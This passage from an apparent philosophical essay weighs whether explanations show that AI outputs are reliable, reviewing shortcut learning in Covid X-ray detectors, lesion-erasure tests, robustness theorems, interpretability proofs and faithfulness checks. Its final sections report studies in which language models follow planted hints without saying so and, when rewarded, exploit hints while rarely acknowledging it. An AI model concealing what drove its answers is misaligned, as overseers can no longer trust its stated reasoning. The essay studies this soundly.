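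DeGrave and colleagues measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive film a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give 0.5. On new films from the collection they had trained on, the two sets of networks scored 0.992 and 0.995. On films from the other collection, they scored 0.76 and 0.70, roughly halfway between their earlier scores and guessing.

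This drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of Covid, and simpler networks did no better. The stricter count mattered because the Covid films in scientific papers probably showed clearer signs of the disease than those from Spain, where some patients had tested positive without any visible signs, and that difference could have caused the drop.

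Saliency maps made with Expected Gradients sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also often highlighted arrows, the diaphragm, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The map for one positive film highlighted only the diaphragm.

The researchers then trained another network to make negative films look positive and positive ones look negative. This network made the lungs denser or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently added or removed markers and changed the borders. The Covid detectors reliably classified the redrawn films differently from the originals. Since the network changed several things at once, this result does not show which changes affected the classifications.

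To test particular features, they altered films by hand. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative film, because marker style differed between the sources. On the negative film, the network's probability of Covid went from about one in a million to almost exactly one half. On the positive film, it fell only from over 99.99% to just under 99%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score by as much as the marker swap had, and only four raised the negative film's score by more. When they moved the shoulders on a negative film up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be on the positive films, the probability of Covid rose from about one in 76,000 to just under 1%.

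These experiments are good evidence that the markers and shoulder position influenced the output, but weaker evidence about whether particular reports were insensitive. The network still classified the positive film as positive without its marker, so it might have been relying on the lungs, other shortcuts, or both. Editing the signs of disease out of the lungs and leaving the rest of the image unchanged would have tested sensitivity more directly.

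DeGrave and colleagues nevertheless concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of Covid, because about half of it disappeared on films from elsewhere and some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that also work there. For example, a network can tell men's films from women's in either collection, which would help it if Covid were more common in one sex. Their conclusion is an estimate, but their reasoning shows that good results at a new hospital can't rule out shortcuts.

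Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a system on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each test for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can distinguish the positive films in a collection from the negative ones, the shortcut is available to any system trained on that collection. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of Covid X-rays, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. A system trained only on those three could hardly have learned to rely on sharpness or contrast, though the collections may contain other shortcuts that nobody has thought to look for.

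### Removing the evidence from current models

More recent systems can answer written questions about an image, which gives them another way to be right without using the evidence. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight openly available systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. On a group of questions whose answer was always yes, a language model that never received the X-rays answered 91.8% correctly.

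They then kept the question fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. A correct answer should have changed if the new patient differed on the relevant finding, and stayed the same otherwise. Google's Gemma-4-26B changed 53.6% of its correct answers when the finding differed and 22.3% when it didn't, so its answers depended on the finding, but not very closely. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% and 13.6%, so whether the finding was present made almost no difference. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question.

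Some of these failures may be due to the reference answers, which came mostly from written radiology reports. Two radiologists who read 200 of the cases agreed with those answers only 86% and 82% of the time. Replacing the whole image also changes much more than the finding. *ModaLens* (2026), which uses similar swaps, says that they measure sensitivity to the image, not whether the answer rests on the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also blacked out the region where radiologists had marked the finding. This changed 29.8% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 9.6% when they blacked out a region of the same size at a matching position elsewhere.

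Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by removing just the finding. They used software to fill in the area of a polyp, tumour or other lesion so that it looked like the surrounding tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. They then calculated what they call the *evidence sensitivity gap*:

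gap = P(model denies the lesion | lesion erased) − P(model denies the lesion | control edit)

A model "denies" a lesion if it answers "absent" or abstains. The gap is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and for one that answers "absent" whenever it detects any editing.

The nine models were correct on 83% to 89% of the images that contained a lesion, but they still reported a lesion in 41% to 62% of the 219 images from which it had been erased. Their gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. None of the models reported a lesion when the image was a blank grey square, so their answers didn't depend on the question alone.

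Some lesions may have survived the erasure. Two specialists who didn't know which images had been edited examined 36 of the erased ones and still saw the finding in 16. The nine models reported the finding 43% of the time on the other 20, which the specialists accepted as free of it. The sample is small and more radiologists are still reading the images, but imperfect erasing does not seem to explain the whole result. If these figures are roughly right, the models fall far short of Roush's threshold, which requires a model to stop reporting the lesion in more than 95% of such cases.

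Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with the lesion erased and on control-edited images. It marked the lesion as absent in 90.4% of the erased images and 14.6% of the control images. To check that an early version wasn't just detecting the edit, they pasted the lesion back into the erased images. That version marked the lesion as absent in only 7% of these, compared with 87% when the lesion was missing.

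This would normally be excellent evidence for the system link. But when the researchers gave MedScope-4B unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, some with a polyp and others from the same video without one, its gap was only 0.243, no better than before the special training. Gemini 4, the best commercial model on the erased images, had a gap of 0.466 on these frames. In a further test, MedScope-4B also answered "absent" for all 100 collapsed lungs, having seen only four in its first stage of training. So a model can respond correctly when someone erases the evidence and still be poor at distinguishing real images that contain the evidence from real images that don't. After the researchers later added ordinary images to the training, the new model's gap on unedited frames from another hospital was 0.612.

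### Correlated signs and evidence that falls short

Features that usually occur together are hard to test separately. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one finding at a time to normal chest X-rays. In all four models they tested, adding one finding changed the predictions for others. For example, adding a lung mass raised one model's scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. This suggests that the models treat any sign of illness as a sign of other illnesses too. But the generator often added an enlarged heart that wasn't requested, so some of the extra predictions may have been correct. Training a model on the edited X-rays mostly removed the problem. However, the model then tended to miss findings that occurred together, because each edited X-ray was supposed to have only one.

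Correlation can also make a sensitive report look insensitive. Suppose that heart failure has enlarged a patient's heart and filled the lungs with fluid, and that a system reports an enlarged heart because of the fluid. If we edit the film to make the heart look normal, the fluid is still there and the system still reports an enlarged heart. But if the patient's heart had really been healthy, there might have been no fluid either, in which case the system would not have made the report. The fluid differs from the ward's marker in this respect. To choose the appropriate test, we need to know what caused the fluid, and we can't learn that from the system's workings.

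One output can also have several correct explanations. If a film has both clouded lungs and a marker, the "both" system's report would have been different without the clouding, and also without the marker. A doctor who is told only about the clouding would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the system ignores markers. Removing one sign at a time doesn't change the "either" system's report, so a researcher who tested the signs separately might conclude that neither mattered. Several explanations, including some that change more than one feature, show which features the output depends on better than the single closest explanation does.

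Finally, a system can use real evidence that isn't good enough. In the Allen School's account, DeGrave gives the example of a system that judges a patient more likely to have Covid because they are old. If Covid is more common among older patients, age is evidence of it, but the patient would have been just as old without Covid.

Even if an explanation shows that a Covid detector relies on the right part of the lungs, the detector's output may not track whether the patient has Covid. Suppose the explanation establishes that the detector reports Covid whenever the lungs are clouded and never otherwise. At a clinic where 3% of the patients without Covid have clouded lungs, the detector correctly gives a negative result to the other 97%. On a ward full of people with other kinds of pneumonia, where 60% of the patients without Covid have clouded lungs, it correctly gives a negative result to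 only 40%. The explanation is the same in both places, so a doctor who wants to rely on a positive result also has to know what else could be clouding this patient's lungs.

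## Using explanations to show that correct outputs reliably follow

A system's report of disease is safe if the patient would also have been ill in the other close cases where the system gives that report. To support a claim of safety, an explanation has to let us work out in which cases the system's outputs are true, and a list of the features the system uses is not enough for that. We then need some reason to think that the close cases are among those where the outputs are true.

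Vandenburgh gives the example of a tiny classifier that has to report whether a number x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports that x is 1 if z is greater than 0.5. There are only four possible inputs:

| x | y | z | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x is 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | x is 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x is 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | x is 1 |

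Every report is true, so every report is safe, even though y affects the calculation. Integrated Gradients works like Expected Gradients but uses one chosen reference input instead of averaging over many. If we apply it to z in the last row, with the first row as the reference, x scores 1.15 and y scores 0.15. The nonzero score for y correctly shows that the classifier uses an irrelevant feature, but y never changes the report.

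If we replace 0.3 with −0.6, z falls to 0.4 in the last row, and the classifier wrongly reports that x is 0. It still uses both numbers, and x still has the larger score, so "mostly x, and to some extent y" describes both classifiers equally well. The formula distinguishes them, and it also covers values of y that nobody has tried. When x is 1, the original classifier is right as long as 1 + 0.3y is greater than 0.5, which is true when y is greater than about −1.67. When x is 0, it is right whatever y is.

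### Keeping the same answer and giving a true one

Engineers often test for *robustness*, which is easy to confuse with safety. An output is robust if the system gives the same output for all sufficiently similar inputs. Safety requires instead that the output would still be *true* in the close cases where the system gives it. An X-ray system that always reports "disease" is robust, but its correct reports are unsafe if the patients could easily have been healthy. A good thermometer that reads 38.0°C would have read 38.1°C if the patient had been slightly warmer, so its reading can be safe without being robust.

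Robustness matters more on the broader versions of safety that Pritchard and Williamson use to deal with broken calculators, because these also cover other beliefs that the person could easily have formed in the same way. Suppose a small sticker would make a car's camera system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If someone could easily have put the sticker there, the output "stop sign" is unsafe on the broader versions. The possibility of a sticker doesn't make it unsafe on Sosa's version, because the sign would still be a stop sign. When the truth is the same in all the close cases and the actual output is correct, the broader versions require the output to be robust.

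Vandenburgh argues that safety depends on how likely an attack is where people use the system, so a system doesn't have to withstand every possible attack. Attackers can sometimes change how a system classifies an image by altering a single pixel. Similarly, people can't always detect a convincing lie, but they can still learn from others when nobody is likely to be lying. A hospital can therefore make its system's reports safer by controlling who can alter the images, without changing the system. This won't work for a program that detects bots on social media, because the people running the bots supply its inputs. And if one altered pixel can change a diagnosis, the hospital should also check whether dust or a faulty sensor could do the same.

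### Why a useful classifier can't be robust everywhere

Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that we can't reasonably demand robustness for every input. Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

- We can change any realistic input into any other by a continuous series of changes, passing only through realistic inputs.
- Two inputs are relevantly similar if the distance between them is less than some fixed number ε, which is greater than zero.
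- If a behaviour is trustworthy, then whenever the system shows it for one input, the system also shows it for every relevantly similar input.

The theorem says that only *trivial* behaviours can then be trustworthy, meaning those that the system shows for every input or for none.

To prove it, suppose that classifying an image as a 2 is trustworthy but not trivial. Then the system classifies some image as a 2 and some other image, say of a 7, as something else. We can gradually change the first image into the other and pick out a chain of images along the way, each less than ε from the next. The next image in the chain is relevantly similar to the first, so the system must classify it as a 2 as well. The same holds for each later image, so the system must classify the 7 as a 2, which contradicts our assumption. Hornischer compares this to Williamson's argument that we can feel cold without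 being in a position to know it, which follows someone in tiny steps from a cold dawn to a hot noon.

For example, suppose an X-ray system measures how clouded the lungs are on a scale from 0 to 1 and reports disease above 0.5. If ε is 0.01, the report at 0.505 is not robust, because the system would not report disease at 0.497. With a different cut-off, reports close to the new cut-off would have the same problem.

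Hornischer treats robustness as the counterpart of safety for AI systems, but the theorem does not apply to safety as we have defined it, because a safe output can change when the truth does. Suppose that patients have the disease exactly when the true clouding is above 0.5, and that the system's measurement is never off by more than 0.02. If the system reports disease only when it measures more than 0.52, and otherwise gives no verdict, every report of disease is true and therefore safe. But a report based on a measurement of 0.521 is not robust, because the system would give no verdict at 0.519.

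A similar chain does show that a system that makes mistakes can also give correct reports that are unsafe. Suppose a system reports disease for one sick patient and one healthy patient, and that we can get from the sick patient's film to the healthy patient's in steps shorter than ε without the report ever changing. If films less than ε apart count as close cases and every correct report is safe, then the report is true for the second film in the chain, then for the third, and so on up to the healthy patient's film. But the report for that film is false, so at least one correct report along the way must be unsafe. An explanation that shows where the system starts to go wrong can help us find such reports.

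Hornischer's main theorem does not depend on a particular measure of distance or on being able to change any input into any other. It shows that four principles together make trustworthy behaviour trivial:

- **Factivity:** if a system shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- **Robustness:** trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- **Countermodels:** if a system does not show a trustworthy behaviour for some input, there is an input for which it robustly does not show it.
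- **Moore-closure:** if a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the fact that small changes can't trick the system into it.

Here "trivial" means that if the system shows the behaviour for one input similar to a given input, it shows it for all such inputs. Any useful definition of robustness must therefore violate at least one principle.

Hornischer considers two weaker definitions. The *non-uniform* definition requires only that each input have some margin of its own, however small. The reports at 0.505 and 0.5001 now both count as robust, with margins of 0.005 and 0.0001. This definition gives up the countermodels principle and avoids triviality, but it is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever its score is above 0.9, and the score varies continuously with the input. Even a score of 0.9001 will stay above 0.9 if the change to the input is small enough, so every "yes" counts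 as robust, however badly the network was trained.

On the *probabilistic* definition, a behaviour is robust if it persists with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.7, when we pick a similar input at random, with closer inputs more likely. Suppose that clouding is normally distributed around its actual value with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that the cut-off is 0.5. A report of disease at 0.51 then persists with probability 0.84, so it is robust, while a report at 0.502 persists with probability 0.58, so it is not. Hornischer thinks this definition is promising but needs more work. It has a problem familiar from lotteries, which is that two outputs can each be robust when the pair is not. If each persists with a probability of 0.8, independently of the other, they persist together with a probability of only 0.64, which is below the threshold. A system that always gives the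 same answer passes all three tests of robustness, so none of them can replace a test of whether the answers are true.

### Using an explanation to look for errors

Vandenburgh argues that we can use an explanation to search for close cases in which the output would have been false. Suppose a system correctly classifies a bird as a gull, and an explanation highlights the water behind it. We can replace the gull with a warbler, keep the water, and run the system again. If it still outputs "gull", we have found a case in which the same output is false. If that case is also close, the original output was unsafe. DeGrave and colleagues searched for errors in much the same way when they swapped the markers on X-rays.

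Using an explanation to choose test cases can be much more efficient than testing at random. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a warbler over water, a random test set of 1,000 photographs has less than a 10% chance of including one. Someone who knows that the system relies on water can make as many such images as they need.

But making an image doesn't show that the situation in it could easily have happened. Vandenburgh acknowledges that animals and their backgrounds are not independent, and suggests that we might treat them as independent because we can change each one separately. I don't think this is enough. We can edit a warbler into a photograph of water however rarely warblers fly there, so we still need to know which birds live in the places where the photographs are taken.

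The search is also better at finding errors than at ruling them out. If the explanation leaves out a feature the system relies on, we won't know to change that feature. And a system can use a feature it shouldn't without making any mistakes, as the classifier with the irrelevant y shows.

### The right feature in the wrong hospital

A system can also use the right feature and still give unsafe reports. For example, Vandenburgh's Covid detector mistakes SARS for Covid. Suppose the detector responds to lung damage that both diseases cause, so it reports Covid for everyone with either disease and for nobody else.

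At one hospital, 1% of the patients it reports as having Covid have SARS. If we count a possibility as close only when its probability is above 5%, as we did with the fake barns, the correct reports of Covid there are safe. At another hospital, 30% of the patients it reports as having Covid have SARS. A patient there who has Covid could easily have been a SARS patient with the same report, so all the reports of Covid are unsafe, including the 70% that are correct. The explanation is the same at both hospitals, as it was with the detector that went by clouded lungs.

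An overall success rate can hide this. Suppose 50 hospitals use the detector and each gets the same number of positive reports. If SARS accounts for 1% of those reports at 49 hospitals and 30% at the 50th, 98.4% of all the positive reports are true. Williamson denies that safety is just a low risk of error, and someone who agrees with him might not count even the reports at the 49 hospitals as safe.

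Moving the detector from a hospital with few SARS patients to one with many is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases used to build or test a system and the cases it is later used on. According to Vandenburgh, a system has to work only under the shifts we expect, not under every possible one. An explanation can help us decide which shifts to worry about. If we know that the detector responds to damage that SARS also causes, we can ask a hospital how many SARS patients it has before we install the detector there. We would not have known to ask this if we had only the detector's good record at the first hospital.

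Explanations can also cause distribution shifts. If a bank reveals that its system favours people with several credit cards, applicants may open new accounts without becoming any more likely to repay a loan. The system's previously safe predictions could then become unsafe.

### Deriving a guarantee from a mechanism

Sometimes researchers understand a network well enough to prove a limit on how often it makes mistakes. They use *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out how a network calculates its outputs from its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

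Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that had learned modular addition. This is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 59 hours, for example, 40 + 30 is 11. As Nanda and colleagues describe it, the network converts the numbers a and b into rotations and combines them. It then scores each possible answer c using

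cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is a multiple of 2π divided by the number of hours. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

If w is 2π/59, the answers one hour away from the correct one score 0.994, compared with 1 for the correct answer, so a small error in the calculation could lead to the wrong answer. The networks therefore add the scores for several values of w. Suppose a network uses 12, 18, 21 and 22 times 2π/59 and gives each the same weight. The correct answer then scores 4, and no other answer scores more than 1.89. If we can prove that all of the network's actual scores are within 1.05 of these ideal ones, its answer must always be correct. Such a guarantee requires an ideal calculation that gives the right answer by some margin, and a limit on how far the real network departs from it.

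Nanda and colleagues said they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, and they confirmed their account by removing parts of the network. But Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that this account did not explain how one layer produced its outputs. They studied related networks and found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. From this they proved limits on the layer's error without running it on every input. For the four values of w in their main network, the proved limits on relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. Any limit below 1 is informative, but these are at least ten times the actual errors. They also cover only one step of the calculation, so they do not guarantee that the final answer is right.

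*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves limits on how often final answers are wrong on a simple task. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and report the largest. Each transformer gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies the numbers with the most weight. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the numbers are 50, 45, 45 and 45, the 50 gets 99% of the weight. If they are 50, 49, 49 and 49, it gets only 53%, so errors are more likely when the largest number is only slightly larger than the others. The copying is also less dependable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only one sequence in 7,000.

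The researchers compared proofs that used different amounts of this explanation. The figures are averages over the 151 networks:

| What the proof does | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyses the network's main parts separately | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Uses the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

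The second proof relies on the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It also uses a mathematical property of these networks: if a network is right about certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must be right about the sequences that mix those numbers. The third proof saves more work by approximating parts of the calculation, but it has to assume that whatever it leaves out does as much harm as possible. Its 70.2% is therefore a lower bound on accuracy, and the network may be right about the other 29.8% of sequences too. Leaving out one algebraic trick lowered the proved accuracy to 34.9% for the same networks.

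A proved accuracy bounds the network's reliability over a stated range, here all sequences weighted equally. It doesn't show that a particular answer is safe, but these proofs work by finding groups of sequences for which the network must be right. If the actual sequence and all the close alternatives belong to those groups, the answer is safe. Otherwise, the proof doesn't establish whether it is safe.

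Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to compare explanations in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Using their own explanation, they proved that 45 of the networks were at least 95% accurate. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run every input. They could prove nothing about the accuracy of about half of the networks, many of which turned out not to fit the explanation. An earlier explanation correctly described patterns in individual neurons, but they could not use it to prove anything about the accuracy of any of the 100 networks. An explanation can therefore describe a network's parts correctly without showing that the whole network gets the right answers.

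An explanation of one network may also fail for another that performs the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier work found networks can learn different circuits for modular addition when researchers change the training settings.

### How far these proofs have scaled

On tasks this small, researchers can try every input. Proofs would be more useful for large models, which have far too many possible inputs to test, but researchers had to write the earlier proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to construct a proof automatically from a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to describe the model's internal states as combinations of features.

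The difficulty is that errors build up from layer to layer:

error limit after this layer = K × error limit after the previous layer + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the limit on the total error after ten layers is about 102. The actual error may be tiny, because errors often partly cancel out, but the proof must cover the case where they don't. For the small story-writing models in the study, the method gave informative limits for single layers but not for a whole model.

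Much of the new error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders in which one feature caused most of the effect on each neuron. This raised the leading feature's average share from 30% to 80%, but it also increased the crosscoder's errors in reconstructing the model's internal states by about 20%. The change makes the explanation easier to use in a proof, but the limits for whole models remain uninformative.

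Other researchers certify more modest claims. *BlockCert* (2025) attaches certificates to simplified versions of a transformer's blocks and combines the certificates into a summary of how well the reassembled model reproduces the original. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes an observation about one input, such as which words the network gives most weight to, and proves whether it still holds when the input changes within a limited range. This is closer to what safety requires, because it covers nearby cases as well as the actual one.

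In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the simpler networks that researchers often use as stand-ins for parts of a language model. They proved limits on how far a stand-in could differ from the corresponding part of GPT-2, an early language model, when someone rewords a sentence. The match was worse in later layers. Training a stand-in specifically for this test lowered the limit by about 90% at one layer, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were certain to stay among the top 20 after rewording. This may be partly because GPT-2 is itself sensitive to rewording. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word 21% of the time. Ladner and Althoff examined each layer separately because the methods do not yet work for a whole model.

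Even a proof for a whole model would need an exact definition of a correct answer. Such a definition is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, because the answer depends only on the input. In mathematics, a computer can often check a proof of the answer without anyone understanding the network that produced it. But two patients with identical X-rays can have different diseases, so a proof about a Covid detector could not by itself show that the detector's reports are true.

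## Whether an explanation describes the process that produced the output

A mathematical proof about a network starts from the network's weights, but most explanations come without a proof. A doctor who reads that a system reported disease "because the lungs are clouded" usually can't check whether the system based its report on the lungs. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it describes the process that produced the output. An unfaithful explanation is no evidence for the system link, even if it sounds sensible.

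Suppose a hospital uses rule B, which bases its report on the ward's marker, and has a language model look at each film and write a sentence explaining the report. For one sick patient on the ward, the model writes, "The lower left lung is clouded, which is typical of this disease." The sentence is true, and a radiologist would accept it as a good reason for the correct conclusion, but rule B never used the lung. The sentence is some evidence that the patient is ill, but we can't learn from it what rule B would have reported if the patient had been healthy, or which other patients would have received the same report. So it doesn't help us decide whether the report is sensitive or safe.

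Explanations like this are easy to produce once the answer is known. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) creates them on purpose, using language models' *stated reasoning*, the steps a model writes out before or with its answer. In one set of cases, the researchers gave a model the correct answer and asked for convincing steps that led to it. In another, they took questions the model had got wrong and added a remark in which the user tentatively suggested the correct answer. They kept the cases in which the model now answered correctly and its steps never mentioned the suggestion, and rejected only three for mentioning it. A reader of one of these cases sees what looks like a derivation of the correct answer, although the model got the question wrong without the suggestion.

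Such an answer may still be sensitive. If the user knows the subject, they would have suggested something else had the truth been different, and the model would probably have followed them. The answer then tracks the truth through the user, much as a pupil's belief can track it through a teacher. If the user was guessing, the answer doesn't track the truth. The stated reasoning could be the same in both cases because it leaves out the user, whose knowledge of the subject determines whether the answer is sensitive.

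### Pictures that stay the same when the network changes

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, an early test of feature attributions, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the attributions depended on the network. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output backwards. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map of what it had relied on should have changed a great deal. Maps based on plain gradients did change, but maps made by Guided Backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers randomised the higher layers, and they looked much like the output of a program that finds edges in a picture. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, and some methods again produced maps similar to those for a network trained on the correct labels.

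Such a map is no more help in telling rule A from rule B than a program that highlights the lungs on every X-ray. It can still look convincing because it outlines the object in the image, which is what people expect the network to use. Passing the test proves much less than failing it does, because a map can change whenever the weights change and still be wrong about what the trained network used.

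Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* about methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the input being explained and the output for the reference inputs. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated Gradients has both properties. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, no test based on such scores can reliably determine whether a small change to a feature would raise or lower the output. If a test is right with high probability about every model in which the change raises the output, it is wrong with equally high probability about some model in which the change lowers it, and vice versa.

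A case with a single feature shows how this can happen. Suppose clouding runs from 0 to 1. The film we want to explain has clouding of 0.6, and a system gives it a 0.9 probability of disease. The reference film has no clouding and gets 0.1. If the films differ only in clouding, every complete method must give clouding a score of 0.8. Now consider what three different systems might output if the clouding were 0.5:

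- The first system's output rises steadily with clouding, so it falls to about 0.77.
- The second jumps to 0.9 at the faintest sign of clouding, so it stays at 0.9.
- The third peaks at 0.5 and then declines, so it rises to 0.99.

We can correctly infer from the score that all three would have output 0.1 for the reference film. But if the patient had been healthy, their lungs might not have looked like the ones in the reference film. The theorems concern worst cases. Networks used in practice may behave better, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether a particular network does. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended deciding exactly which change matters and then running the model on inputs with that change.

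Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, use a similar standard, judging explanations of language models by whether they help someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. They built a program that finds odd behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompts to discover what causes it. For example, when asked to explain some code containing a short function, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. After the program renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

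The researchers then showed such conversations to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, along with a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Opus could also consult one of three tools that read a network's internal states. One answers questions about those states, another describes them in ordinary language, and the third lists the features active in them. Opus predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from the conversation alone. Replacing Opus with models from OpenAI and Google gave the same result.

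The tools nearly always described both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they hardly ever connected the two. The tool that writes descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. Although these tools don't produce feature attributions, they share the weakness of probes, which can find information in a network that its output doesn't depend on. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and other methods that change internal states, because those come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict, so their result isn't evidence against such methods.

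### Hints that models follow without mentioning them

Stated reasoning can be unfaithful in two ways. The steps may have no effect on the answer, or they may affect it but leave out something else that also affected it. Researchers have tested for the first by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it, and found that how much this changes the answer depends on the task. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes work with probes on models that settle on an answer early and then keep producing steps as if they were still working it out.

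To test whether an explanation describes the process that produced the output, researchers add a hint to the prompt and see whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A, or added a suggested answer to the question. Across 13 kinds of question, hints towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. They read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

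*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering. It used six kinds of hint and looked only at cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

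Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave similar hints to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of the six hints, which always pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as having influenced a model if the model switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the stated reasoning openly relied on the hint. For comparison, a second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. Each hint was used in 5,976 runs:

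| Hint | Answers switched | Hint acknowledged (Sonnet) | Hint acknowledged (second method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone broke into the answer key and found this answer | 3,232 (54%) | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 (47%) | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 (34%) | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 (26%) | 69.9% | 60.4% |
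| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 (11%) | 35.5% | 68.6% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, switched only 186 answers, and Sonnet did not judge those.

The two methods differ most on the professor. The second accepts any reasoning with a phrase like "the professor believes", but a model can mention the professor, write out what looks like an independent derivation, and still arrive at the professor's answer. A reader would then think the answer depended on the derivation. Sonnet's stricter figure is therefore more useful for judging sensitivity.

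Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. Each model answered each version of a question only once, and a model that gave two options similar probabilities might have switched after any small change to the prompt. In those cases, reasoning that didn't mention the hint may have been faithful. This matters most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which switched the fewest answers in the table. The results also depend on the exact wording. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints here, compared with 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young thinks the difference is probably because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have been updated.

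People who see only the final answer learn much less. Young searched for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A word search can't show this, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, and a model can mention a professor without recognising that the professor changed its answer.

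All of these hints either pointed to wrong answers or were counted whether or not they helped. To decide whether a *correct* answer is sensitive, we need to know how often models mention hints that help them. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If other models do the same, their stated reasoning is least complete when their answers are correct.

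Incomplete reasoning can still be useful evidence. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that a professor's remark determined a model's answer, and that the model would acknowledge the remark 53.9% of the time if the remark determined the answer, and never otherwise. If the reasoning doesn't acknowledge the remark, the probability that it determined the answer falls to about 0.32. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 25%, the probability would fall only to 0.43. The omission is some evidence that the remark didn't matter, but it isn't strong evidence in either case. The calculation also needs a rate measured on similar cases, which we rarely have for influences that nobody planted.

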